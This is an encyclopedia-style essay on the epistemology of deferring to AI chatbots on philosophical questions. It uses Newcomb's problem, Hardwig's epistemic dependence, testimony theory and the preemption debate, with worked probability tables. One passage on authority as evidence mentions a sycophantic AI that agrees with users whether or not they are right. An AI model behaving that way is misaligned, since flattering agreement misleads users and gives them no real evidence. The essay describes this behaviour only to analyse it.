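# Accepting Philosophical Conclusions from AI on Authority

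## What does it mean to accept an AI's conclusion on authority?

Accepting a conclusion on authority, or deferring, means believing it because a source judged more reliable states it, without assessing the reasons for it. People get most of their beliefs about medicine, history and the natural sciences this way, from doctors, teachers and books. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long treated deference as a problem because a person who defers can say who holds the conclusion but not why it is true.

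Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots are a new kind of source. They are built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, and they answer questions about free will or the moral status of animals as readily as questions about chemistry, usually with an argument. A user can check an answer about chemistry in a table or a laboratory, but there is usually no comparable way to check a philosophical answer. The user then has only the system's assertion, its argument, and their own judgement of both.

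### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory (the study of rational choice), is a convenient test case because it takes only a few lines to state and philosophers have argued about it for more than fifty years. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969).

A person faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take the opaque box alone, or both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was that the person would take that box alone. The predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. (Nozick's version had two opaque boxes and spoke only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor. The transparent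 box and the 90% come from Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, who wanted a figure to calculate with.)

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one box uses expected value: multiply each payoff by its probability, given the choice, and add up the results.

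- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The predictor need not even be very good. With these sums of money, one box comes out ahead at any accuracy above 50.05%.

The argument for taking both boxes uses dominance. One option dominates another when it does better in every state the world could be in. The predictor has already acted, and nothing the person does now can change whether the million is in the opaque box. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 rather than nothing. Taking both boxes therefore yields $1,000 more in either case.

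Each side can explain where the other goes wrong. Dominance reasoning fails when the choice affects which state obtains. For example, someone who smokes because smoking is pleasant with or without cancer overlooks that smoking causes cancer. Expected-value reasoning of the kind above fails when the choice is only a sign of the state. Schmidtz and Wright retell a case of Nozick's in which Joe does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a heritable disease that is genetically linked to a taste for academic life. Joe would like to be an academic but considers becoming an athlete, since athletes are less likely to be that man's sons. Nozick thought this a wild way to decide, because Joe's career cannot alter his parentage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the phrase "auspicious but not efficacious" in a related case, and it fits this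 choice too. The two sides disagree about whether a rational person should count what a choice indicates or only what it brings about. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that the choice had no causal effect on the contents, and one box if they could not rule out such an effect.

Nozick tried Newcomb's problem on friends and students, and reported that to almost everyone "it is perfectly clear and obvious what should be done". But they split about evenly on the answer, and many thought the other half were being silly. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), readers who wrote to Martin Gardner after his 1973 *Scientific American* column on the problem favoured taking one box by 5 to 2. Newcomb also chose one box. Isaac Asimov wrote in to say he would take both, as an assertion of his free will.

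### Four responses to an AI's answer

Suppose a user asks an AI system about Newcomb's problem. The system answers that taking one box is correct and includes the expected-value calculation.

The user may take the system's word, which is accepting on authority in the sense already given. All the user's reasons then concern the system, such as its training on more decision theory than the user will ever read, or its record of right answers on other subjects. The calculation is not one of those reasons, and the user may not have looked at it. Someone can defer in this way without grasping the conclusion at all. Engel, in *Believing, Accepting, and Holding True*, uses a separate term, "holding true", for an attitude of this kind, which people can have without understanding what they believe.

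A user may instead follow the argument, seeing how the figures in the calculation lead to the result and adopting the conclusion because of them. This feels like independent judgement but may fall well short of it. Nothing in the two lines of arithmetic indicates that a dominance argument exists. A user who can repeat the arithmetic but has neither worked it out nor tested it is relying on second-hand reasoning.

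Verifying a conclusion means establishing, without relying on the source's word, that it is well supported. Anyone can redo the multiplication, but other parts of the check take more thought. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with observing that the predictor's 90% accuracy can be read in more than one way. Suppose there are 1,000 players. The predictor expects 100 of them to take one box and is right about 90, and expects 900 to take two and is right about 810, so 900 of the 1,000 forecasts are correct. In total, 180 people take one box, but only the 90 whom the predictor expected to do so find $1 million. One-boxers in this group therefore average $500,000, not the $900,000 in the AI's calculation. The AI's figure is right only if the 90% holds for each choice separately, a condition that is easy to leave out. The user must also decide whether these conditional probabilities are the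 right ones to use for a choice that cannot affect the boxes. Philosophers disagree about that, and redoing the arithmetic will not help.

The user may also act on the answer without believing it. L. Jonathan Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, distinguished belief from acceptance. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel it true when one considers the matter. To accept it is to adopt a policy of "including that proposition or rule among one's premisses" when deciding what to do or think in some context. Frankish (2004), in *The premising machine*, starts from this definition of acceptance. A person may have such a policy whether or not the proposition feels true. Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of a lawyer who accepts her client's innocence while trying the case, although the evidence has convinced her that he is guilty.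 She need not keep accepting it at brunch with friends. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, likewise holds that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another.

A user who accepts an AI's conclusion on authority takes it to be true because of who stated it, while a user who accepts it in Cohen's sense uses it as a premise and may doubt it or even think it false. A user can decide whether to reason and act from the AI's answer, but nobody can believe at will that one box is correct. Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* makes the same point about believing that a given team will win the pennant.

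Alston thinks this attitude fits a good deal of philosophy. He describes a philosopher who has weighed the arguments on free will and finds that they favour the libertarian view, on which people make free choices that prior causes do not determine. She is too impressed by the opposing arguments to feel sure, but she still accepts the view, in that she announces it as her position, defends it and draws consequences from it. If many philosophers hold their positions in this way, then a user who firmly believes an AI's philosophical conclusion may be more confident than the people who know the arguments best.

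### Hardwig's case for relying on experts

The best-known defence of deferring is John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig begins with things he believes but has no evidence for, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there are too many for one lifetime. Epistemic dependence is the resulting condition of having good reason to believe something only because someone else has the evidence for it.

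Hardwig asks whether a layperson who has no evidence for a claim can rationally believe it because she has good reason to think that an expert has carried out the inquiry that yields such evidence. He concludes that she can, even if she has not done the inquiry, could not do it, perhaps could never learn to do it, cannot judge the merits of the expert's evidence and may not understand it. Hardwig himself believes the theory of relativity, for example, although he struggled with freshman calculus and cannot read the relevant books. He argues that if such beliefs were not rational, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and they would become more so as the culture came to know more, since each member would hold a smaller share of the evidence.

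A natural reply is that B should study the subject until B can check what A says. Hardwig calls this a romantic ideal. A talented person might escape dependence on any particular expert, but someone who tried to escape it everywhere would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Checking up on the experts offers no way out either. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other doctors, and then depends on those doctors. Hardwig goes further and says that a layperson may raise objections but must leave the expert to judge them, and may have to concede that an objection is bad while it still seems good. (Whether an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons altogether, as the preemption view has it, is a separate dispute.)

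Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, which reports 47 observations of charmed particles. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then split into five regional groups to analyse the results, and one group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig suggests that either a person can know such a result without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no single member does.

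Hardwig's argument is hard to reject for particle physics, but it applies more narrowly than its tone suggests, and he states most of the limits himself. He considers only claims for which there is evidence. He defines an expert by sustained inquiry, and says that experts are less likely than others to be mistaken wherever such inquiry is necessary and effective for settling the question. When experts disagree and no ranking of them settles the matter, he grants that the layperson must either suspend belief or believe on some nonrational basis. In a footnote, he also sets moral reasoning somewhat apart, describing it as dialogue among presumed epistemic equals.

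### Locke and Kant on thinking for oneself

Hardwig is arguing against an old and respectable tradition. John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690) that holding other people's opinions makes us "not one jot the more knowing", even when the opinions are true. He thought that a conclusion known by the person who worked it out is mere opinion in someone who accepts it because of a revered name. Locke notes that Aristotle was a knowing man, but that nobody ever thought him so for blindly embracing another person's opinions. He compares borrowed opinions to fairy-money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when the receiver comes to use it.

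Locke's complaint concerns knowledge, and a user could accept all of it and still hold that believing a reliable source is rational. Hardwig conflicts with Locke when he claims that people can know things at second hand. Even there he leaves room for Locke, because if the community is the knower, knowing still requires understanding and evidence, though no one person needs to have all of it. The individual then lacks an understanding of why the conclusion holds. *On epistemic dependence* (Shevchenko, 2024) lists a gap between knowledge and understanding among the undesirable results of adopting Hardwig's thesis uncritically. Locke's fairy-money comparison applies best to this gap. A user who accepted one-boxing in Newcomb's problem on an AI's word has no understanding to draw on when someone describes Joe and his two possible fathers and asks whether the cases differ.

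Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay *What is Enlightenment* calls it immaturity to be unable to use one's own understanding without another's guidance, and treats this as a fault of character when the cause is a lack of resolution and courage. It is comfortable, he wrote, to have a book that understands for me, a pastor who has a conscience for me and a doctor who judges my diet for me. The doctor is a weak example today, since Hardwig's patient with a heart complaint is surely right to see the cardiologist. Kant's criticism applies only to people who have the understanding and decline to use it, so it does not cover a man who defers about relativity because the mathematics is too hard for him. It applies much more closely to the user facing Newcomb's problem, who needs only simple multiplication and some patience to work through it.

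### When authority is good evidence, and why philosophy is a hard case

An authority's word is evidence for a claim to the extent that the authority would be less likely to say it if it were false. Courts and hospitals rely on such evidence every day. Logic textbooks list the appeal to authority as a fallacy, and "A says so, therefore it is true" is invalid as a deduction, since any authority can err. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a source picks the right one nine times in ten, whichever it is. For someone who starts at even odds, the source's answer raises the odds in its favor to 9 to 1. If the source would have given the same answer regardless of the truth, its answer does not change the odds, however well it argues. A sycophantic AI system agrees with users whether or not they are right, so its agreement is not evidence for a view the user has already hinted at.

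Hardwig would object to the word "evidence" here, because he reserves it for what counts toward the truth of p itself. He says that the case for p gets no stronger when B discovers that A has one. He adds that most of his argument still holds if we grant only that B's reasons depend on A's. They do in this example, because the 9 to 1 odds depend entirely on how A arrives at correct answers.

An appeal to authority goes wrong when something makes the source's word an unreliable guide to the truth. The source may be speaking outside its field, have an interest in the outcome, be unable to admit a mistake, or be protecting colleagues. Hardwig observes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, because peers can expose bias by testing the argument directly, while laypeople have only the source to rely on. An appeal also goes wrong when someone uses it to end a discussion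 among people who can weigh the reasons themselves. For example, the fact that a distinguished decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem does not show which step of the dominance argument is false.

Philosophy fits this picture badly. Its reasons are more accessible than those of particle physics, since anyone can think about Newcomb's problem without an accelerator, and the main arguments fit on a page. That weakens the case for deferring. Disagreement among philosophers weakens it further, because Hardwig's layperson was supposed to defer to expert opinion, and experts are divided on Newcomb's problem. The answer also can't be confirmed by proof, observation or outcome independently of who gave it. Playing the game for real money wouldn't settle the question, because defenders of two boxes already accept that one-boxers would win $900,000 on average and two-boxers $101,000. They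 reply that the predictor favoured one sort of person before anybody chose, and that each one-boxer would still have received $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

Some people may still be better at philosophy than others. Hardwig notes that he can understand studies of the mass media's effect on voters without being competent to judge their merits. The same may hold for arguments. Many people can follow the expected-value calculation, but far fewer would notice unprompted that "right 90% of the time" has two readings, or think of Joe and his two possible fathers. An AI system might be good at noticing such ambiguities and thinking of such cases. If it were, its report that taking one box is correct would carry some weight, but the user would still need grounds for thinking it better placed than the philosophers who disagree with it. Its right answers about chemistry do not obviously supply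 those grounds, and Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer to check it against.

Hardwig held that when experts are divided, laypeople can only suspend belief or believe on a nonrational basis. Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance adds another option for someone who has to choose. A contestant in Newcomb's problem cannot wait for philosophers to agree. They can accept the AI's answer as a premise for this one decision and take only the opaque box, without believing that one-boxing is correct or that the AI is a reliable source on the question.

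## Is an AI's answer testimony, and does it matter who wrote an argument?

Hardwig's layperson defers to someone who has investigated a question, believes the answer and reports it. Epistemologists call such a report testimony, meaning a statement that someone offers as true and from which others may learn that it is true. A chatbot can output a sentence that a decision theorist might write, such as "taking one box is correct", but it is unclear whether anyone has then offered it as true.

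Whether an AI's answer counts as testimony could matter because philosophers disagree about how much a hearer needs before believing what she hears. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, gives the example of hearing that the main road is closed, either from a friend with a good record or from a new neighbour about whom you know nothing. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, so they would accept the friend's word but not the neighbour's. Anti-reductionists treat testimony as a basic source of justification, like perception, so they can allow belief in the neighbour too, provided nothing counts against it. If an AI's answer is testimony, a user might hope for the same default permission to believe it. DuVall thinks this hope fails because none of the main accounts of testimony justifies believing a language model merely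 because of what it outputs, though a model can be a credible expert under the right conditions.

### What a testifier needs

On the simplest account, testimony passes knowledge from speaker to hearer, so the speaker must first know the thing, and therefore believe it. Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist who accurately teaches her pupils the theory of evolution while rejecting it herself. Lackey argues that the pupils still come to know it. If she is right, an AI system's lack of belief would not by itself stop a user from learning from it. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current systems have no genuine mental states, and therefore no beliefs, but acknowledges that some philosophers are more optimistic.

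Most accounts also require an intention to inform. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, surveys them and finds some room for exceptions. Sylvia Plath did not write her diaries for the people who read them after her death, yet readers learn from them. Lackey therefore counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information, or if a hearer reasonably takes it to do so. An AI's answer appears to meet the second condition, but Lackey excludes it by restricting testimony to persons. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", but adds that discovering the voice is automated does not take away a traveller's grounds for believing the train time. The railway case is easier than the chatbot case, however, because the announcements she has in mind are recordings,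 whereas nobody composed the chatbot's sentence about Newcomb's problem.

A testifier must also be answerable for what it says. Sanford Goldberg, whose work Freiman discusses, counts a statement as testimony only if we can assess its source as rational and responsible. When a computer gives false information, Goldberg observes, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, "but not the computer itself". A chatbot is answerable in a limited sense, because it can reply to a user's objections. But it has no reputation of its own to lose in the conversation, and its developer is unlikely to apologise for a mistaken thesis in decision theory. Freiman describes this as a problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an output that nobody can easily say who is responsible for its truth.

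In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where someone accepts responsibility for them. That seems too strict as a claim about evidence. If a navigation system is right about road closures 99 times in 100, a driver has good reason to believe it, and a disclaimer in the terms of service does not change how often it is right. Their argument is stronger when nobody has measured the error rate. Someone who will be held responsible for an error has a reason to check, so her willingness to accept responsibility for a claim is some evidence for it. An AI's answer on Newcomb's problem usually comes with neither a measured error rate nor a person who accepts responsibility for it.

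### Testimony in a revised sense

Freiman keeps the traditional concept of testimony for humans and introduces a new one, "AI-testimony". On his definition, a person obtains knowledge from AI-testimony if an AI generates an output that states or implies a proposition, no other human is directly involved in generating or delivering the output, the person experiences it much as she would a human's statement, and the proposition is true. The definition leaves out intention and responsibility, which Freiman attributes to the people and institutions behind the technology.

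As written, these conditions are too easy to meet. Suppose a badly built chatbot chooses between one-boxing and two-boxing at random, then generates a fluent paragraph defending its choice. If one-boxing is correct, about half of its answers satisfy every condition, but a reader who believed one of them would be right by luck and would not know that one-boxing is correct. Freiman may be assuming that the AI is reliable, but the user needs to find out whether it is.

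Bell objects that the definition also leaves out cases it should cover. For example, a student gets essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union from several language models and hands in the best one as her own. Her professor recognizes the fraud but learns something about Soviet media from the text. Because the student selected the essay, a human was arguably involved, so the definition may not apply. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, thinks AI can give testimony and that an intermediate category such as "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary.

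Rico Hauswald revises a different concept, epistemic authority. Philosophers usually define an epistemic authority as someone whose superior knowledge or ability lets them inform us through testimony. On Hauswald's functional account, as Bell reports it, an authority is anything, with or without a mind, that indicates the truth of a proposition strongly enough that we should believe it. Bell replies that tree rings would then be authorities on the age of trees, which reduces authority to reliability. Someone who only wants to know what to believe could accept that consequence, since tree rings are an excellent guide to a tree's age, but "authority" would then mean no more than "reliable indicator".

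In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues against Hauswald that something that cannot be held accountable cannot be an epistemic authority. According to a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine (IBME), Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini conclude that AI systems cannot be epistemic experts and have at most weak authority in certain contexts.

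Bell prefers to leave the concepts as they are and reason about an AI *as if* it were a human testifier, wherever the differences do not affect the question. Suppose one AI system recommends taking one box and another recommends taking two. Bell recommends judging them as a layperson would judge human experts, by their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. The analogy is useful but less safe than Bell suggests. Ten AI systems trained on much the same text may agree because they share a mistake (a correlated error), so their agreement can be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who worked separately.

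### An instrument reading

Goldberg restricts testimony to responsible agents, which suggests classifying beliefs based on a chatbot's answers as instrument-based instead. A belief formed by reading a thermometer is instrument-based. The thermometer asserts nothing, and the reader relies on a regular connection between the height of the column and the temperature. Treating a chatbot the same way has the advantage of directing attention to its calibration rather than to whether it is sincere or sounds thoughtful.

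Freiman objects that the concept was made for signs and indicators, whereas a conversational AI produces sentences in ordinary language. A thermometer that reads 38 degrees gives no reasons for the reading, but the answer "take one box" usually comes with an expected-value calculation that the user can examine. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds difficulties with the instrument category and argues that testimony alone does not cover everything people do with conversational AI. It proposes a classification that shifts the focus away from the AI's properties. That seems sensible, since two users can receive the same output and form their beliefs differently, one by trusting the calculation and the other by working through it.

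### Knowledge from a source that has none

A third position is that an AI system can produce knowledge even if it has no knowledge to pass on and does not fit the usual definition of a testifier. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, defends a version of this position by arguing against a family of principles that seem to rule it out.

An ordinary closure principle runs forwards. If you know that p, and competently infer q from it, you know that q. Counter-closure principles run backwards, from what someone ends up knowing to what must have been in place at the source:

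- **Inference.** If someone believes q solely through a competent inference from p, and knows that q, then she knows that p.
- **Testimony.** If a hearer believes p solely on a speaker's testimony, and knows that p, then the speaker knows that p.
- **Understanding.** If a hearer comes to understand something solely through a speaker's testimony, then the speaker understands it.

All three express the idea that inference and testimony pass on knowledge or understanding but cannot create it. The principle for testimony implies that if an AI system knows nothing, nobody can come to know anything solely by taking the system's output as testimony.

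Baggio begins with a counterexample to the principle for inference. A man checks his expensive watch, sees 2:58 p.m., and concludes that he is not late for his 7 p.m. meeting. The time is actually 2:57. His premise is false, so he does not know it, but he surely knows that he is not late. According to Baggio, this is because a nearby truth, "it is about 2:58", could replace the false premise and still support the conclusion. Not every false premise has such a substitute. For example, someone who wrongly thinks his classmate Nogot owns a Ford may conclude that a classmate owns one. He does not know this, even if another classmate, Havit, happens to own one.

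Baggio discusses testimony using Stella and two similar cases. Lilith teaches her pupils the science of climate change accurately although she privately denies it. HealthBot-X, an imaginary AI system with no beliefs, suggests a diagnosis of a rare neurological disorder that doctors had missed for five years. Baggio argues that in all three cases the hearers learn because the source handles the relevant material competently, regardless of what it believes or whether it believes anything. Baggio follows Lackey in rejecting the objection that the teachers are only conduits and the pupils really learn from the textbooks, because a creationist could have written the textbook too, and because we would happily credit Stella with teaching her pupils if she believed what she taught.

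The AI case is weaker than the classroom cases because HealthBot-X also recommends an antibody test to confirm the disorder. If the doctors know the diagnosis because of the test, they do not know it *solely* on the AI's word, so the principle for testimony does not apply.

Baggio also mentions a more modest principle, which requires only that the original source in a chain of testimony know the truth. Stella and Lilith are not counterexamples to it, because biologists and climate scientists know what the two teach. An AI's answer to a textbook chemistry question can satisfy it in the same way. Hila (2025), in *The epistemological consequences of llms*, thinks this is all language models can do, since they transmit knowledge that is already justified. Baggio disagrees and cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as a source of new knowledge.

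Neither route helps much with Newcomb's problem. An AI trained on the literature has learned from both one-boxers and two-boxers, so its answer can't be traced back to a source known to be right, and nobody can test a new answer the way researchers test a predicted protein structure. Baggio's argument removes one objection to learning from an AI, that it believes nothing, but gives a user no reason to think the AI's answer to Newcomb's problem is right.

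### Does text screen off thought?

A user who gets an argument along with the answer may feel that it doesn't matter who wrote it. The dominance argument for taking both boxes is equally good whether Nozick wrote it or a chatbot generated it. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* supports this with the idea of "epistemic reach", on which a speaker's state of mind matters less when you can check the truth yourself. If someone makes an idle remark about one of Monet's haystack paintings, you can look at the painting and see whether the remark fits. But when an insomniac friend lies about having slept three hours, you can only work from what he said and why he might have said it.

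TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that authorship still matters. The essay's central claim is that text does not "screen off" thought, meaning that after you read a text, learning about the thinking behind it can still tell you something more. On this view, two identical texts can deserve different treatment if they came about differently, because readers also want to learn about the thinking that produced the words. They want to ask what the writer meant, which alternatives she discarded and what still confuses her. They also keep track of how often she has been right, and expect her to stake some reputation on what she says.

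Readers also want to trace claims to their origin. In one of TsviBT's examples, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. But Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, so David has one source where he thought he had two. Text from a language model makes this tracing difficult because it tends to restate a rough consensus without citing sources.

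Some commenters thought the essay went too far, and pointed out that language models do correct themselves and look things up during a task. TsviBT replied that the essay was about the kind of investigation that creates interesting new concepts. Another commenter compared two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. The other is a collection of first-person accounts of abuses in the Vietnam War, gathered from veterans in nursing homes. The accounts would become worthless if they turned out to be AI output, while the number would keep its value.

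Philosophical arguments fall between these two. A reader can check the validity of the dominance argument without its author's help. But many philosophical arguments rest partly on reports of how a case strikes the writer. When a philosopher writes that choosing a career to affect one's parentage seems absurd, part of the evidence is that it seemed absurd to someone who had thought about it. When a language model writes the same sentence, it is unclear what the sentence reports.

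### Authorship as evidence about the argument

In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gave another reason to care about authorship, in a blog post that Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes at length. He grants that "a sound argument is a sound argument", whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and often cannot follow the details outside their own specialism, so they need evidence about the quality of the evidence. He argues that a human expert's authorship is evidence that a text deserves attention, and would still be evidence if an AI had generated an identical text. He adds that an expert's choice of words reflects things she may not know she is sensitive to, and that an author who passively approves AI text is likely to accept an approximate word where she would have chosen a better one.

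A calculation shows how this fits with the claim that arguments stand on their own. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of the arguments from one source are sound and 20% of those from another. The table gives the probability that an argument from each source is sound, given that a reader has examined it and judged it sound. One reader judges correctly 80% of the time and another 99% of the time, and each is equally accurate on sound and unsound arguments.

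| | Reader right 80% of the time | Reader right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Source with 60% sound arguments | 86% | 99% |
| Source with 20% sound arguments | 50% | 96% |

The source of an argument hardly matters for an excellent reader, because her own examination settles nearly everything, but for an ordinary reader it determines whether an argument she accepts is probably right or has only about an even chance of being right. Most people who ask an AI about Newcomb's problem are closer to the ordinary reader, and they may do worse than 80% if fluent writing hides gaps in the argument.

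Schwitzgebel's case for favouring human authorship rests entirely on his claim that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs". One commenter on Daily Nous thought both parts of that claim were open to challenge. If AI systems came to produce sound philosophical arguments more often than human experts do, the same reasoning would favour the AI's text.

Dale Miller replied that authorship matters much less once a good journal has published a paper. He thought publication in *Ethics* was such strong evidence of quality that knowing a human wrote the paper adds little. A commenter called Marketeer made a similar point. Another, Grumpy Logician, answered that published papers vary greatly even in top journals, and that the author's judgement still counts because she has usually thought harder about the topic than any reviewer. Miller agreed that he would rather read a philosopher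 he respects, but doubted that an unknown human had much advantage over an AI. He seems right about that comparison, which would limit Schwitzgebel's point to authors the reader knows something about. Miller's argument about publication doesn't extend to a chatbot's answer to a user, which hasn't been reviewed.

Matthew Braham asked whether anyone would refuse to read an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Kris Rhodes replied that the relevant question is whether to read a text that merely claims to contain such a proof. Kenny Easwaran said that someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI had told him about generating roughly 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. By that person's account, several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of open problems, and about ten were worth reading. Mathematicians can sort through such papers because they have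 agreed methods for checking proofs. Patrick Lin argued that philosophy usually has no such methods beyond logic. Braham thought some philosophical claims could be checked too, such as Kant's claim that his formulations of the categorical imperative are equivalent.

A commenter called Meme described a subtler effect after feeding a half-written paper to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and finding some of the reasoning that came back hard to follow. Meme would have assumed that a human author's passage made sense and was worth working through, but had no such confidence in Claude's. Philosophy relies heavily on readers' patience with difficult passages, since its arguments often look wrong at first. A reader who isn't patient with AI text may miss a good argument, but one who is patient with all of it may waste time on passages that make no sense.

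### If AI systems had beliefs

Several of these conclusions would change if AI systems turned out to have beliefs and intentions. Bell says we could then treat them straightforwardly as members of categories once reserved for humans. Freiman's separate concept would lose much of its purpose. Baggio could no longer use HealthBot-X as an example of a source without beliefs, though Stella and Lilith would remain.

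Even if an AI had beliefs and intentions, it would not automatically be answerable for what it says. Young children have both, and adults do not hold them fully responsible for what they say. The gap that Sparrow and colleagues describe would remain until someone could call the AI to account or a person accepted responsibility for its output. TsviBT says the objection to passing off AI text as one's own would still apply if language models were genuine minds. A commenter observed that much the same is true of text by a human ghostwriter.

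Schwitzgebel's argument would still hold as well, because it depends on how good a source's arguments tend to be. A reductionist would still want positive reasons to think the AI reliable. She would also have a new worry, because a source with beliefs and intentions, unlike a thermometer, can lie, as the insomniac does.

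## How much should an authority's verdict count against your own reasons?

Suppose a user has the positive reasons a reductionist requires, and knows that an AI system is right about a class of questions more often than she is, though how anyone could know this about philosophy is a separate and harder question. She still has her own reasons. For example, she may have worked through the dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and found it convincing before the AI answered that she should take only one. On the preemption view, the authority's verdict replaces her own reasons on the question, so the dominance argument no longer counts. On the total-evidence view, she should weigh the verdict together with the argument.

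### The track-record argument

Linda Zagzebski adapted the preemption view from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains the view before rejecting it, using Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who treats the law as an authority stops because the law requires it. She does not weigh her hurry against the law or count the risk of an expensive ticket as a further reason to stop. Zagzebski thinks belief on authority works the same way. The hearer still has her other reasons but does not use them to settle the question. She may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that believing what the authority believes is more likely to lead her to the truth, or to a belief that survives her own reflection, than working it out herself.

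The main argument for the view comes from Raz. Suppose you are wrong more often than the authority on some range of questions. You make up your own mind first, then give the authority's answer some extra weight where it disagrees with you. Raz says your rate of mistakes falls to the authority's when you end up siding with it, but stays as high as before when you still go against it. You can therefore reach the authority's level only by letting its judgement replace yours altogether.

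Zagzebski supports this with studies in which people do worse than rats. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light the rest, and subjects predict the next flash. The rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

### A worked example

How much the argument proves depends on what a person does with her own reasons. Take yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. A user is right 60% of the time and an AI 90%, and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the user is. Over 1,000 such questions, the expected results are:

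| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 540 | 60 |
| User wrong | 360 | 40 |

The user and the AI agree on 580 questions, and their shared answer is right on 540 of them (93%). They disagree on the other 420, where the AI is right on 360 (86%) and the user is right on 60 (14%).

Raz's warning is sound for a user who overrides the AI on a whim. If she does so in a quarter of the disagreements, picked at random, she gets 825 answers right instead of 900. Raz even understates the danger, because a user who is wrong 40% of the time overall is wrong 86% of the time when she and the AI disagree.

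A user who weighs the evidence correctly would still choose the AI's answer when she disagrees with it. The AI's verdict gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its answer, and her own opinion gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of hers. When they agree, the odds in favour of the answer rise to 13.5 to 1. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the AI's answer fall to 6 to 1. On both views, she would therefore choose the AI's answer every time and get 900 right.

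A user who discards her own opinion and one who keeps it differ only in confidence. The first is 90% confident in every answer, while the second is 93% confident in the answers she agrees with and 86% confident in those she disagrees with. Both are right about the average, but only the second knows that the AI is wrong twice as often when she disagrees with it. If she has time to check only some of its answers, she should start with those.

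To do better than 900, she needs a signal that picks out disagreements in which she is more likely than not to be right. Since the odds against her start at 6 to 1, the signal's rate among disagreements in which she is right must be more than six times its rate among those in which the AI is right. Suppose the signal is her impression that the AI has misread the question. She has this impression in 30 of the 60 disagreements in which she is right, and in 18 of the 360 in which the AI is right. Overriding the AI in those 48 cases raises her score to 912. If she had the impression in 72 of the 360 instead of 18, the same policy would lower her score to 858. Feeling sure is probably a poor signal. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* cites work by Kruger and Dunning suggesting that people who lack competence in a subject are often unaware of it.

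The figures change if the user got her opinions from earlier conversations with the AI. If all of them came from it, she and the AI always agree, and the shared answer is right 90% of the time, not 93%. A mixture is more likely and more misleading. Suppose she took her view from the AI on half of the questions and thought for herself about the rest. She is now right 75% of the time overall, and may weigh her opinion accordingly. If her errors were independent of the AI's, an answer they agreed on would be 96% likely to be right, and she would be right in 25% of disagreements. The true figures are 91% and 14%, because they disagree only on questions she thought about herself. If she relies on the 75% figure, she will be too confident when the AI agrees with her and too ready to overrule it when it doesn't.

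### Reasons the authority may not have

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, divides critics of preemption into two camps. He places Lackey among the uncompromising ones, who think preemption is never the right response. (Her earlier *To preempt or not to preempt* more mildly says that, as a general policy, we should neither always add to our reasons nor always replace them.) Jäger and Katherine Dormandy are moderates, who allow preemption in some circumstances, for instance when a layperson has no idea about the answer and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

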